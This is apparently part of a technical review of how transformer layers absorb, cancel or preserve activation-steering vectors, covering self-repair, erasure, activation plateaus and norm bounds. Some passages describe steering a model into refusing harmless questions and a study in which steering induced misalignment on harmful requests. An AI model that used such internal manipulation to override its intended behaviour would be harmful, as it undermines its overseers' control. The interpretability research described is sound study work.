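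Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head across a million tokens of the model's training data. If a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

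Self-repair also occurred for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer. In that model, attention and the MLP run side by side, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after those heads. The normalization must therefore have caused the repair. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation, which are proportional to the length of the stream, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

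where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A head that helps to predict a token often writes partly along the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter and $S/S'$ larger than 1. Suppose the ratio is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

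On average across many layers and models, normalization made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. This figure covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. The researchers limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

### Components that write against earlier ones

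The late MLPs in the Chinchilla model are an example of erasure, in which a component reads what an earlier one wrote and writes something close to its negative. Elhage and colleagues had suspected from the weights alone that erasure occurs. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

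Researchers tracked the output of one head in layer 0 by measuring the residual stream's projection coefficient along it. The coefficient stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the earlier head's output and removed about 90 per cent of it. To test whether they were responding to that output, the researchers subtracted it from the input to the six heads' value matrices. The coefficient then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

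This mechanism should also work on an added vector. Adding more of the same direction before layer 2 would presumably make the six heads write more in the opposite direction, as long as the attention weights and normalization changed little. The amount removed would depend on which tokens carried the vector. If only one token carried it, a head could remove the vector there only to the extent that the token attends to itself. But the 90 per cent figure comes from one head in GELU-4L, a tiny model, so it is no guide to how much of a typical steering vector a large model would erase.

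Rushing and Nanda traced erasure in the last MLP to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair often made up for a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. If the same holds for added vectors, how much these neurons cancel will vary with the text.

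### From removing a signal to adding one

Whether these results carry over to steering depends on the mechanism. Suppose an earlier component normally writes a signal $x = 10$, and a later one responds to it. The table shows the sum of the two outputs under three possible responses. The first two are adapted from a toy model by McGrath and colleagues.

| Later component's output | Normal total | Signal removed | 5 units added |
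|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: 10 if the signal is missing, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Recomputation: $10 - x$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three compensate for a removed signal, but a backup component does not weaken an added one. The attention layers that compensated for an ablated one in the Chinchilla model may be backups, so they are weak evidence that a model would resist steering. The erasing MLPs and the heads in GELU-4L are more relevant.

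In a small test, Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output back to the residual stream that feeds the same head. For one head in GPT2-Medium, this reduced the head's direct effect, and adding three or five times the output reduced it further. They call such heads self-repressing. Other heads were self-reinforcing and wrote more of their own output in response. So heads can either counteract or reinforce an added signal, even when the model itself produces that signal.

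Removing a signal usually shortens the stream, so normalization enlarges the remaining logits and supports the original prediction. Adding a vector usually has the opposite effect, because it lengthens the stream and so shrinks the existing logits. Suppose the model prefers token A to token B by 4 logits, and the final shift moves the margin towards B by 1. If the shift is half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes about 1.12 times longer. The new margin is $(4 - 1)/1.12$, or about 2.7, so normalization has increased the steering effect from 1 to about 1.3.

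If the shift instead pushes by 6, B leads by 1.8 rather than 2, so normalization now slightly reduces the effect. The final normalization is a real source of self-repair after ablation, but because it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, it can't restore the original top token after steering. (A vector that points far enough against the stream shortens it, and then the effect has the same sign as in an ablation.)

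### Shifting a diffusion model's estimate of its progress

Rulli and colleagues directly tested how later layers treat an added signal in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. Neither model receives explicit information about how much of the masked answer it has filled in, but probes could estimate this share from a single token's activation.

To steer this estimate, the researchers averaged the activations at each of 100 levels of progress. At every token, they then added the target level's average minus the current level's average. When they did this near the output, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 25 of 28 in Dream, steering towards a later stage made the models more confident in their predictions, and steering towards an earlier stage made them less confident. The KL divergence was about twice that from random vectors of the same length.

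When the steering vectors were injected in early layers, their effect on the output was mostly indistinguishable from that of random vectors. A further experiment examined why by injecting the shift at layer 6 of LLaDA and applying a separate probe at each later layer. The steered readings drifted back toward the unsteered ones and almost matched them in the final blocks.

Steering towards 100 per cent was the exception, as it left a gap even in deep layers. The gap was largest in the early steps, when most of the answer was still masked and the true level was furthest from 100 per cent, and it shrank as the true level rose. At some early steps the shift in the reading lasted up to layer 31, but at later steps it faded within a few layers of the injection.

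The vector for 100 per cent may carry a push towards ending the answer as well as an estimate of progress. When steered towards that level at layer 25, Dream often ended its answers too early, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 68.8 to 23.1. Later layers that correct the estimate would not necessarily remove the push.

### Recomputing the estimate from the input

Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the signal several times across their depth. This is plausible because the answer is in the input, and any layer whose attention can distinguish masked from unmasked tokens could estimate the share again. Steering every token doesn't prevent this, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves the differences between masked and unmasked tokens intact at the injection layer.

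*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) provides some indirect support, from models that recover from corrupted input text. The researchers copied activations between runs to find which tokens mattered for the recovery. In a small controlled model, the corrupted tokens mattered most at first, but the intact tokens mattered more by layers 3 and 4. Pretrained models showed the same pattern. Disabling all eight attention heads in any one layer of the small model hardly reduced its accuracy on average, so the recovery didn't depend on a single layer. However, these models could use intact tokens, while LLaDA had to recover from a shift at every token.

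If recomputation explains the fading, a vector should fade more when it contradicts something later layers can compute from the input. The function vectors of Shih and colleagues fit this prediction, since they remained necessary for many blocks and the shuffled prompts gave later layers little from which to recover the original state. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test. A better test would add the same vector to prompts that contradict it and to prompts that neither support nor contradict it, then compare its projection coefficient at each later layer.

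It is also hard to predict which steering vectors contradict the input. A vector that makes a model refuse a harmless request could do so, even though it seems to add a new behaviour, because later layers could attend to the request again and represent it as harmless.

### Whether the shift itself has gone

LLaDA's probe readings may have returned because later layers wrote a new, larger estimate alongside the added vector, rather than because they cancelled it. Suppose that as the answer goes from 20 to 80 per cent complete, the activations move 3 units along some direction at layer 6 and 30 units along it at layer 25. Adding a vector of 3 units in that direction would raise the reading at layer 6 by 60 percentage points. If the vector reached layer 25 intact, it would raise the reading there by only 6 points, because the later probe is calibrated to larger differences. Nine tenths of the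 change in the reading would have disappeared even though no layer had cancelled any of the vector.

This could happen in LLaDA, where the averages for a given level of progress point in similar directions at most layers. Comparing the lengths of the differences between those averages across layers would show how much of the drift this effect explains.

The probes also became less reliable in the last layers, where linear probes did no better than always guessing the average level of progress and the neural-network probes used in the experiment lost accuracy. A probe whose output hardly varies will give similar readings for steered and unsteered activations, whether or not the shift survived. The loss of accuracy can't explain the recovery in the middle layers, where the neural-network probes still worked well.

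The weak effect of early injection on the output supports the probe readings. If the estimate had moved into directions that the probes couldn't read, steering it should still have changed the model's confidence consistently. But random vectors also changed the output somewhat, so the shift may still have had some effect even though its effect was no different from theirs. Together, the two results show that the progress-specific effect mostly disappeared, but the added vector could still have been present in the stream. Probe vectors in ordinary models can also lose their effect on later readings within a few layers, and they too could still be present in the stream.

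### Tests in ordinary language models

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector into an ordinary left-to-right model and tracked the residual stream. Over the later layers, the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered streams returned towards 1, and the projection onto the steering vector decayed roughly exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively attenuates the disturbance.

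The cosine is weak evidence that later layers cancel the change, because dilution in a growing stream would also move the cosine back towards 1. The projection is stronger evidence, because an unscaled projection can fall only if later blocks write against the vector. The paper also uses attenuation to explain why injections at layer 20 had little influence on the output. This is less convincing, since a vector that fades from layer to layer should fade more when it is injected earlier.

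*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports a larger recovery. About an eighth of the way through each model, the researchers turned the activation almost fully away from its original direction within a narrow subspace closely tied to next-token prediction. By the penultimate layer, the angle had fallen to between 0.19 and 1.72 degrees in seven dense models. Recovery was weaker in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, with 4.30 degrees left in Mixtral and 4.70 in GPT-OSS 120B. On a more varied set of prompts, GPT-OSS 120B was still off by up to about 30 degrees.

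If dilution alone reduced the angle to 1 degree, leaving the misdirected part of the activation at full length, later layers would have to write about 57 times that length along the original direction. The whole stream in GPT2-XL grew only about fivefold over most of its depth. So unless this subspace grows much faster than the stream, later layers must also have cancelled part of the change. They could recompute the original direction from the rest of the stream, which the intervention did not change.

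The stream recovers less well from changes in other directions. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, added several kinds of displacement and measured how much remained relative to the stream. At depth 8, this was 0.26 for a random direction and 0.47 to 0.53 for structured ones. The paper had predicted in advance that later layers would correct the direction produced by the interaction of the merged parts more strongly than the others, but they did not. It also predicted that recovery would depend on direction, which held in all three training runs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise found that robustness to an early change depends on the direction of the change.

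### Correction by the next layer

Some of this cancellation may be part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer outputs in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers added partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and absent from GPT-2 and Phi. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent 5 per cent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

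The researchers tested whether one layer was responding to the other by scaling the first layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in its direction instead, much as in self-repair. So in this case, a response found by removing a signal also occurs when someone adds more of it.

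They also used the Jacobian to find which parts of the output the next layer corrects. Let $q$ be a unit direction and $J$ the next layer's Jacobian. To first order, the layer changes the projection of a small shift along $q$ by a factor of

$$1 + q^\top J q.$$

If $q$ is an eigenvector of the symmetric part of $J$, then $q^\top J q$ is its eigenvalue. For the fifty directions most prominent in the first layer's output, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore removes nearly all of the projection on some directions and increases it by about half on others. For pairs of layers without the opposing pattern, the eigenvalues clustered around 0.

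The information in the shift may continue in another direction even when the symmetric part of the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −1, because the symmetric part leaves out some of what the layer writes at right angles to the shift.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction is one reason steering often needs large coefficients, and they propose choosing directions that the next layer doesn't correct. But they amplified a layer's own output, which differs from token to token, and didn't test fixed steering vectors. A vector computed from the whole residual stream also contains what earlier layers wrote, and some of that has already passed through a correction.

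Fonseca Rivera and Africa added concept vectors to Gemma 2 9B at layer 28 of 42, and later layers did not completely erase them. The opposing pattern usually weakens at that depth, so repeating the measurement with injections at layer 10 or 15 would be a better test.

### Recovery in the text

A model can also return to its original task while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards unrelated topics at every generated token. In 3.8 per cent of responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent of responses.

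This recovery happens across tokens rather than layers, and much of it seems to depend on the preceding text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. A model can therefore use the earlier text to correct a mistake without any layer cancelling the vector. In one example, it switched from an answer about body positions back to the question about probability, but the new answer still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law of optics.

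## Vector norm: small changes are absorbed, large ones are not

How much of a steering vector survives the later layers also depends on its length. Suppose the later blocks write outputs that cancel up to 5 units of any shift. A shift of 4 units disappears, a shift of 20 is reduced to 15, and a shift of 400 is reduced to 395. Real transformers resemble this example at the two extremes. Small changes to a real activation often have little effect in later layers, and normalization limits how strongly the later blocks can respond to a very large vector. Most steering vectors fall between these extremes.

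### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, described activation plateaus in GPT-2 small, which are regions around real activations where changes have little downstream effect. They took the residual stream at the last token of short texts, just after the first block, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial activations sampled from a normal distribution.

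A plot of KL starts flat even when no layer dampens the change. This bias is present whether the starting point is a real or an artificial activation, so the difference between the two plots is evidence that the model processes real activations differently.

A rotation of 40 degrees is large for steering. A vector at right angles to the stream would have to be 84 per cent as long as the stream to turn it that far. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy seas, tested strengths from 5 to 50 per cent, which correspond to rotations of about 3 to 27 degrees. If every direction behaved like a random one in GPT-2 small, vectors of that size would do almost nothing. They can work partly because plateaus are narrower in some directions than in others.

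A second way to find plateaus is to interpolate between two real activations. Researchers take two prompts that differ only in their last token and record the residual stream at that token, $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other. They run the first prompt again with $A$ replaced by $A + \alpha(B - A)$, and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This is the same as steering with the vector $B - A$. The distance

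$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A + \alpha(B-A)) - F(A)\|$$

measures the effect, where $F$ gives the stream after the last layer. If the later layers responded in proportion to the change, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would rise in a straight line. If $A$ and $B$ lie on separate plateaus, it stays near 0, jumps over a narrow range and levels off near 1.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, saw this jump in Qwen2-0.5B between prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in". For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. They interpret this as a sign that the two activations share a plateau. But a straight line can't show that, because a model without plateaus would also produce one, and dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the response.

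They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size, so models learn plateaus. The interpolation itself adds a little to the jump. If $A$ and $B$ have equal lengths and are at right angles, the point halfway between them is 29 per cent shorter than either, so a small step there turns the normalized stream twice as far as the same step at either end. This effect was also present in untrained models, and their curves were still nearly straight, so it can't explain most of the jump.

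The researchers mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, and say that Gemma is an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models when they rotated activations at an early layer. The exception may therefore depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

### How the plateaus form

In follow-up experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025, the plateaus became flatter, and the boundary between them sharper, with every layer the change crossed. For the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the boundary somewhat more than late ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim relied on this pattern when they rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer.

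A weak effect in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary. Suppose a layer moves a point that is a fraction $x$ of the way from $A$ to $B$ to the fraction $3x^2 - 2x^3$, a gentle S-shaped curve. A point at 40 per cent moves to 35 per cent after one layer, then to 28, 20, 10 and 3 per cent after the next four. A point at 60 per cent reaches 97 per cent after the same five layers.

The MLPs produce this effect. When the researchers held every attention output at its average over the interpolation, the curves hardly changed, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the boundary, and more neurons switched on or off there than elsewhere. This suggests that a small change crosses few of the neurons' thresholds and so leaves most of the MLP's output unchanged. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*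 (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of the effect to MLPs in more recent models.

Normalization doesn't seem to be necessary for this pattern. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. But that model was first trained with LayerNorm, so a model trained without it from the start might behave differently.

A curve can be flat even when no block has cancelled the change. Suppose $A$ and $B$ start 10 units apart, and the experimenter moves the stream 4 units from $A$ towards $B$. Suppose also that the later MLPs still write the same output as they would at $A$, while at $B$ their output differs by 90 units, at right angles to the original gap. The shift is still 4 units long, but $A$ and $B$ are now about 91 units apart, so the relative distance has fallen from 40 to 4 per cent. The shift has lost its influence because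 the MLPs didn't respond to it, even though its projection coefficient is still 1. To distinguish this case from cancellation, an experiment has to measure the projection as well as the relative distance.

### Whether plateaus require error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress these small disturbances, or they would build up from layer to layer. This error correction should produce plateaus, where small changes to the stream have little effect on the output.

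A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that the result would hold even without superposition. The commenter argued that a model that handles ordinary text well must already tolerate small differences in its activations, because many slightly different prompts call for the same answer. Training doesn't force the model to behave consistently around artificial activations, so we should expect the contrast between real and artificial ones. Heimersheim agreed that superposition isn't the only possible cause, but thought that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction.

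The objection gives a reason for training to favour robustness, which is compatible with the MLP results on how a model achieves it. Learned thresholds that filter out small differences would be enough, without a special mechanism to correct interference between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim find some support for error correction but accept that plateaus could reflect learned robustness. They also raise the possibility that real activations lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that later layers map small departures back onto it.

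### Basins and steering

Finlayson and colleagues studied larger changes by rotating activations through a full circle in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They measured how fast the output of a few layers moved as the input turned. It moved slowly in the region around a real activation, which they call an attracting basin, and fastest at about 90 degrees from the activation. On a circle through two real activations, the speed peaked between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance showed no such peak and usually seemed to share one region. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

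There was also evidence of cancellation. Real activations usually get longer as they pass through a block, but the artificial ones got shorter at many layers, so the outputs of those blocks must have pointed partly against them. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at about the natural rate, which suggests that the model had moved them into a more ordinary region. These activations were wholly artificial, though, and a steered activation is a real one with a vector added, so the result may not carry over to steering.

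On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers steered only the first token of a response, moving its activation into a region that refusals normally occupy, and the model refused a harmless question. They used a higher strength than is usual when steering every token.

A more precise test steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese at layer 16, comparing a fixed strength, tuned in advance, with a strength chosen for each token to land the activation in the middle of the next basin. Choosing the strength for each token raised the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was Chinese from 68.1 to only 69.1 per cent on Wikipedia text, and from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent on other web text. On the other web text, picking the best strength for each token in hindsight gave 82.4 per cent. The gains are statistically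 reliable and the basin method needs no tuning, so the basins do predict something about steering. But the gains are small, which means that a fixed strength already works for most tokens.

### Why later layers can't cancel a very large vector

A very large vector survives for a different reason. RMSNorm rescales whatever a block reads, so its output satisfies

$$\|n(h)\| \le \sqrt{d}\,\max_i|\gamma_i|,$$

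however long the stream $h$ is. With 4,096 dimensions and no gain above 1, a block never reads a vector longer than 64. An attention head averages linear functions of such vectors, with weights that sum to one, so its output has a maximum length too. An MLP is a continuous function of an input of limited length, so the same is true of its output. Adding up a finite number of blocks gives a finite total. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this argument to prove that the summed output $R(\alpha)$ of the blocks after the injection layer stays bounded as $\alpha$ grows.

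The proof leads to a simple guarantee about survival. Let $B$ be a length that the summed outputs never exceed, with or without steering. The response is the difference between two such sums, $R(\alpha) - R(0)$, so its length is at most $2B$. Even if all of it points against the added vector, the projection coefficient after the last block satisfies

$$c_L = 1 + \frac{(R(\alpha) - R(0))\cdot\alpha v}{\|\alpha v\|^2} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2B}{\|\alpha v\|}.$$

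If the summed outputs of the later layers never exceed 50 in length and the added vector has length 400, at least 75% of the vector survives along its own direction, and the final shift lies within about 14.5 degrees of that direction. If the vector has length 100, none of it is guaranteed to survive.

The argument assumes that the vector is added to the residual stream itself, that skip connections carry it forward unchanged, and that every later block normalizes its input. It applies only to tokens that receive the vector, since the shift at other tokens comes entirely from the later blocks' response to it. Finlayson and colleagues observed the same behaviour in the layers they tested, whose output approached $x$ plus a constant vector for very long activations $x$. Once a block's output has stopped changing, lengthening the vector can't make the block cancel any more of it.

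### How large the vector has to be

The proof doesn't give a value for $B$, but the growth of the stream sets a minimum. Without steering, the summed outputs equal the difference between the stream's final value and its value at the injection layer. If the stream is 100 units long at the injection layer and 400 at the end, $B$ is at least 300. The guarantee then doesn't cover vectors shorter than 600 units, six times the stream's length at the injection layer. To guarantee 0.75, the vector would have to be at least 2,400 units long. The strengths tested in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* would give vectors of 5 to 50 units in this example.

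So the guarantee is far too weak to cover ordinary steering. Ordinary vectors may still survive, because the worst case would require the summed outputs to reverse direction at full length. The actual response is probably much smaller than $2B$, but it has to be measured. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) plots the lengths of attention and MLP outputs at each layer of Qwen 3 models as they solve school mathematics problems. The sum of such lengths is an upper limit on the length of the summed outputs, but only for the runs measured, so a useful value of $B$ would also need measurements from steered runs.

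When the vector's norm is below the guaranteed range, later blocks may still cancel much of the vector, as the falling projection in *Detecting the Disturbance* suggests. These blocks may be able to cancel only a limited amount, which could help explain why steering LLaDA towards 100 per cent completion left a lasting gap in the probe readings, if that vector was longer than the others.

### What the model predicts in the limit

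As $\alpha$ grows, the added vector eventually dwarfs everything else in the stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if every token is steered, the logits then approach

$$n(\pm v)\,W^\top,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding and the sign is that of $\alpha$. (With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, $v$ must not have the same value in every coordinate.) The prompt doesn't appear in this expression. The vector has survived completely, and everything the model knew about the text has been diluted to nothing.

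Experiments on eleven models are consistent with this. At $\alpha = 200$, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector. Most related tokens became more likely at first and then less likely, as a few tokens took up most of the probability. In some cases, punctuation became most likely and the text degenerated.

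The researchers also measured how much steering worsened the models' predictions of a million tokens of web text. The loss rose slowly near $\alpha = 0$, in proportion to $\alpha^2$ according to their theory. It levelled off at large $\alpha$, where the output no longer depended on the input and stayed close to the prediction that the vector would give by itself. This differs from an activation plateau, where the output stays close to the unsteered one.

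### The natural-scale test

Shih and colleagues asked whether vectors that work in practice are of a size that the model itself produces. For each test prompt, they took the activation on a correct prompt minus the activation on its shuffled version, at the block and token where they steered. The length of this difference is the natural change. They then shortened the function vector to that length and tested it again, on 64 prompts per model. They also tried replacing the activation with the correct one at that block alone. Effects are shares of the gain from copying in correct activations at the selected block and every later one:

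| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Present to past tense | English to Spanish |
| Length of the function vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Median natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of the correct activation at one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At natural length, the vectors had less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering doesn't have to recreate the activation the model reaches when it does the task by itself. The evidence is strong in these two settings, especially because the correct activation also did almost nothing when they inserted it at a single block.

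The shortened vector's small effect is weaker evidence that the later layers absorb small vectors. The vector was shortened by a factor of 77 in Qwen, and dividing the full effect by 77 gives 0.007, the same as the measured effect. In Llama the factor was 26, and dividing by it gives 0.032, which is above the measured 0.017 but inside its 95 per cent interval. A model that responded in strict proportion to the vector's length could have produced both results without a plateau. Strict proportion is unlikely, though, because removing the part of the vector with a first-order effect left the full-length effect almost unchanged in the supplementary test. Measuring the effect at several intermediate lengths would show whether it has a threshold.

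The ratios of 77 and 26 also depend on where the researchers measured the natural change. The vectors come from heads in much later blocks than the steered ones, so at block 7 or 8 much of the difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt may not have reached the last token yet. Much of the rest comes from the coefficients, because the researchers multiplied the averaged head outputs by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. If the reported lengths include these factors, the outputs themselves were about 14 units long in Qwen and 2 in Llama, or roughly five and three times the natural change.

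Later layers don't absorb every edit of natural size, and such an edit can work well if it changes something those layers use. In one version of the puzzle experiment, Shih and colleagues edited the stored state by adding a difference between average activations, and the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases. A function vector for the same version produced the intended next state in 64.3 per cent of cases, and the change it made to the stream was only 2.19 times as large as the edit. The model had been fine-tuned to write down its state, which probably made the edit easier.

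### What survival at large norms means

The bound on the response does not depend on what the vector represents, so a random vector that is long enough survives just as surely as one for refusal or translation. A projection coefficient near 1 for a very long vector is therefore not evidence that the model uses that direction naturally, or that later layers process it as a meaningful state. Supporting either claim would require showing that the steering vector survives better than matched control vectors, preferably at a length the model produces on its own.

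A large vector's direction can still affect the answer. In Llama, four other vectors of equal length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, far below the function vector, with the random vector lowest. In Qwen, a random vector scored only 0.175, but the structured comparison vectors outscored the function vector. The effect of large vectors was therefore much more task-specific in Llama than in Qwen, even though the bound applies equally to both.

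### Loss of coherence

Longer vectors also damage the text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and scored the coherence of the model's answers to 313 harmful requests. At a coefficient of 1, all 313 answers passed. At 3, only 63 passed, and at 5, only 4. These coefficients aren't comparable with those for a single layer, because skip connections carry all sixteen added vectors forward and their effects accumulate.

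The steering strengths that work best often also damage the model's output. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as the strength rose. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar trade-off for personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering towards an extreme persona made coherence collapse at smaller coefficients than steering towards neutral answers did. Tests of knowledge and fluency didn't predict the collapse, so a steered model can do well on standard benchmarks and still write incoherent answers.

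*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the damage to steered activations that drift from natural ones in length or direction. It shrinks each steered activation to its length before steering and limits how far it can move along $v$, and it reports that the two measures together consistently improve results. Rescaling changes how much of the vector survives. If the stream is 100 units long and the vector adds 400 at right angles to it, the sum is about 412 units long. Shrinking the sum to 100 leaves about 97 units of the vector and 24 of the original stream.

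Rescaling doesn't change the normalized input to the next block, but it makes the stream a quarter as long, so block outputs of the usual size can turn it back toward its original direction much more easily. This may be part of why rescaling helps coherence. It also means that raising the coefficient can no longer guarantee that the steering vector survives, because the added part can never be longer than the stream was before steering.

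## Directions that later layers read strongly

Two steering vectors of the same length, added at the same layer, can have very different effects on the output, partly because each later component responds much more to some directions in the residual stream than to others.

An MLP neuron multiplies the normalized stream by its input weights. Leaving normalization aside, if those weights have length 1, a 4-unit shift along them changes the neuron's input by 4. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a 4-unit shift in a random direction typically changes that input by 4/64, or about 0.06. Attention heads and the unembedding also begin by multiplying the stream by fixed weights, so they too respond more strongly to some directions than to others. A component whose input weights respond strongly to a direction is called a reader of that direction.

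### Why readers could make a vector last

Later blocks can respond to a vector only through their input weights, so a vector that those weights read strongly should change the blocks' outputs more than a vector of equal length that they read weakly. These changes are added to the residual stream, where other components can read them. The vector can therefore still influence the logits even if dilution has made its original share of the stream too small to affect them directly.

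This argument assumes that later components read what a responding neuron writes, since otherwise the effect ends there. The argument also assumes that the components that read the vector don't write against it. In GELU-4L, six heads removed about 90 per cent of an earlier head's output, so they must have read it strongly. A neuron whose input weights match the vector may also fail to respond on a given token because its gate is closed. Components that read the vector strongly make a large response more likely, but only a measurement can show whether that response carries the effect forward.

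### Gain along different directions

To first order, a small shift $\alpha v$ at the injection layer becomes $T\alpha v$ at layer $m$, where $T = (I+J_m)\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})$ is the product of Jacobians derived earlier. The gain along $v$ is

$$g(v) = \frac{\|Tv\|}{\|v\|}.$$

A singular value decomposition splits $T$ into perpendicular input directions $r_i$, each with its own gain $\sigma_i$ and its own output direction $u_i$. For a vector of length 1,

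$$g(v)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(r_i\cdot v)^2.$$

Suppose the stream has 4,000 dimensions, and the later layers have a gain of 20 along 30 input directions and 1 along the rest. A vector along one of the 30 grows twentyfold. A random vector has about 0.75 per cent of its squared length in those 30 directions, so its gain is about 2.

Gain has an advantage over inspecting input weights because $T$ includes the outputs of the components that read the vector. If those outputs cancel the vector, the gain falls. But a high gain doesn't mean that the vector keeps its direction, since the output direction $u_i$ can point in any direction. To first order, the projection coefficient of a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top T v$, which can be zero or negative even when $\|Tv\|$ is large.

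### How many directions matter

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured gain at the output of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the Jacobian $J$ from one token's residual stream to the logits and weighted the logit changes by the unsteered probabilities $p$:

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

The sensitivity along a unit vector $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$, the probability-weighted standard deviation of the logit changes per unit of $v$. It also predicts the KL divergence, which should be about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top G v$ for a small steering strength $\alpha$. Shafran and Geva compared this prediction with the measured KL for 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128 and found close agreement.

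They then counted the effective number of sensitive directions from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$:

$$N = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If 30 eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero, $N$ would be 30. The median $N$ was 23.3 in Qwen2.5-7B, 24.8 in Gemma-2-9B, 30.1 in Mistral-7B and 47.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. These medians are 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the stream's dimensions. $N$ was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose with depth to between 37 and 97.

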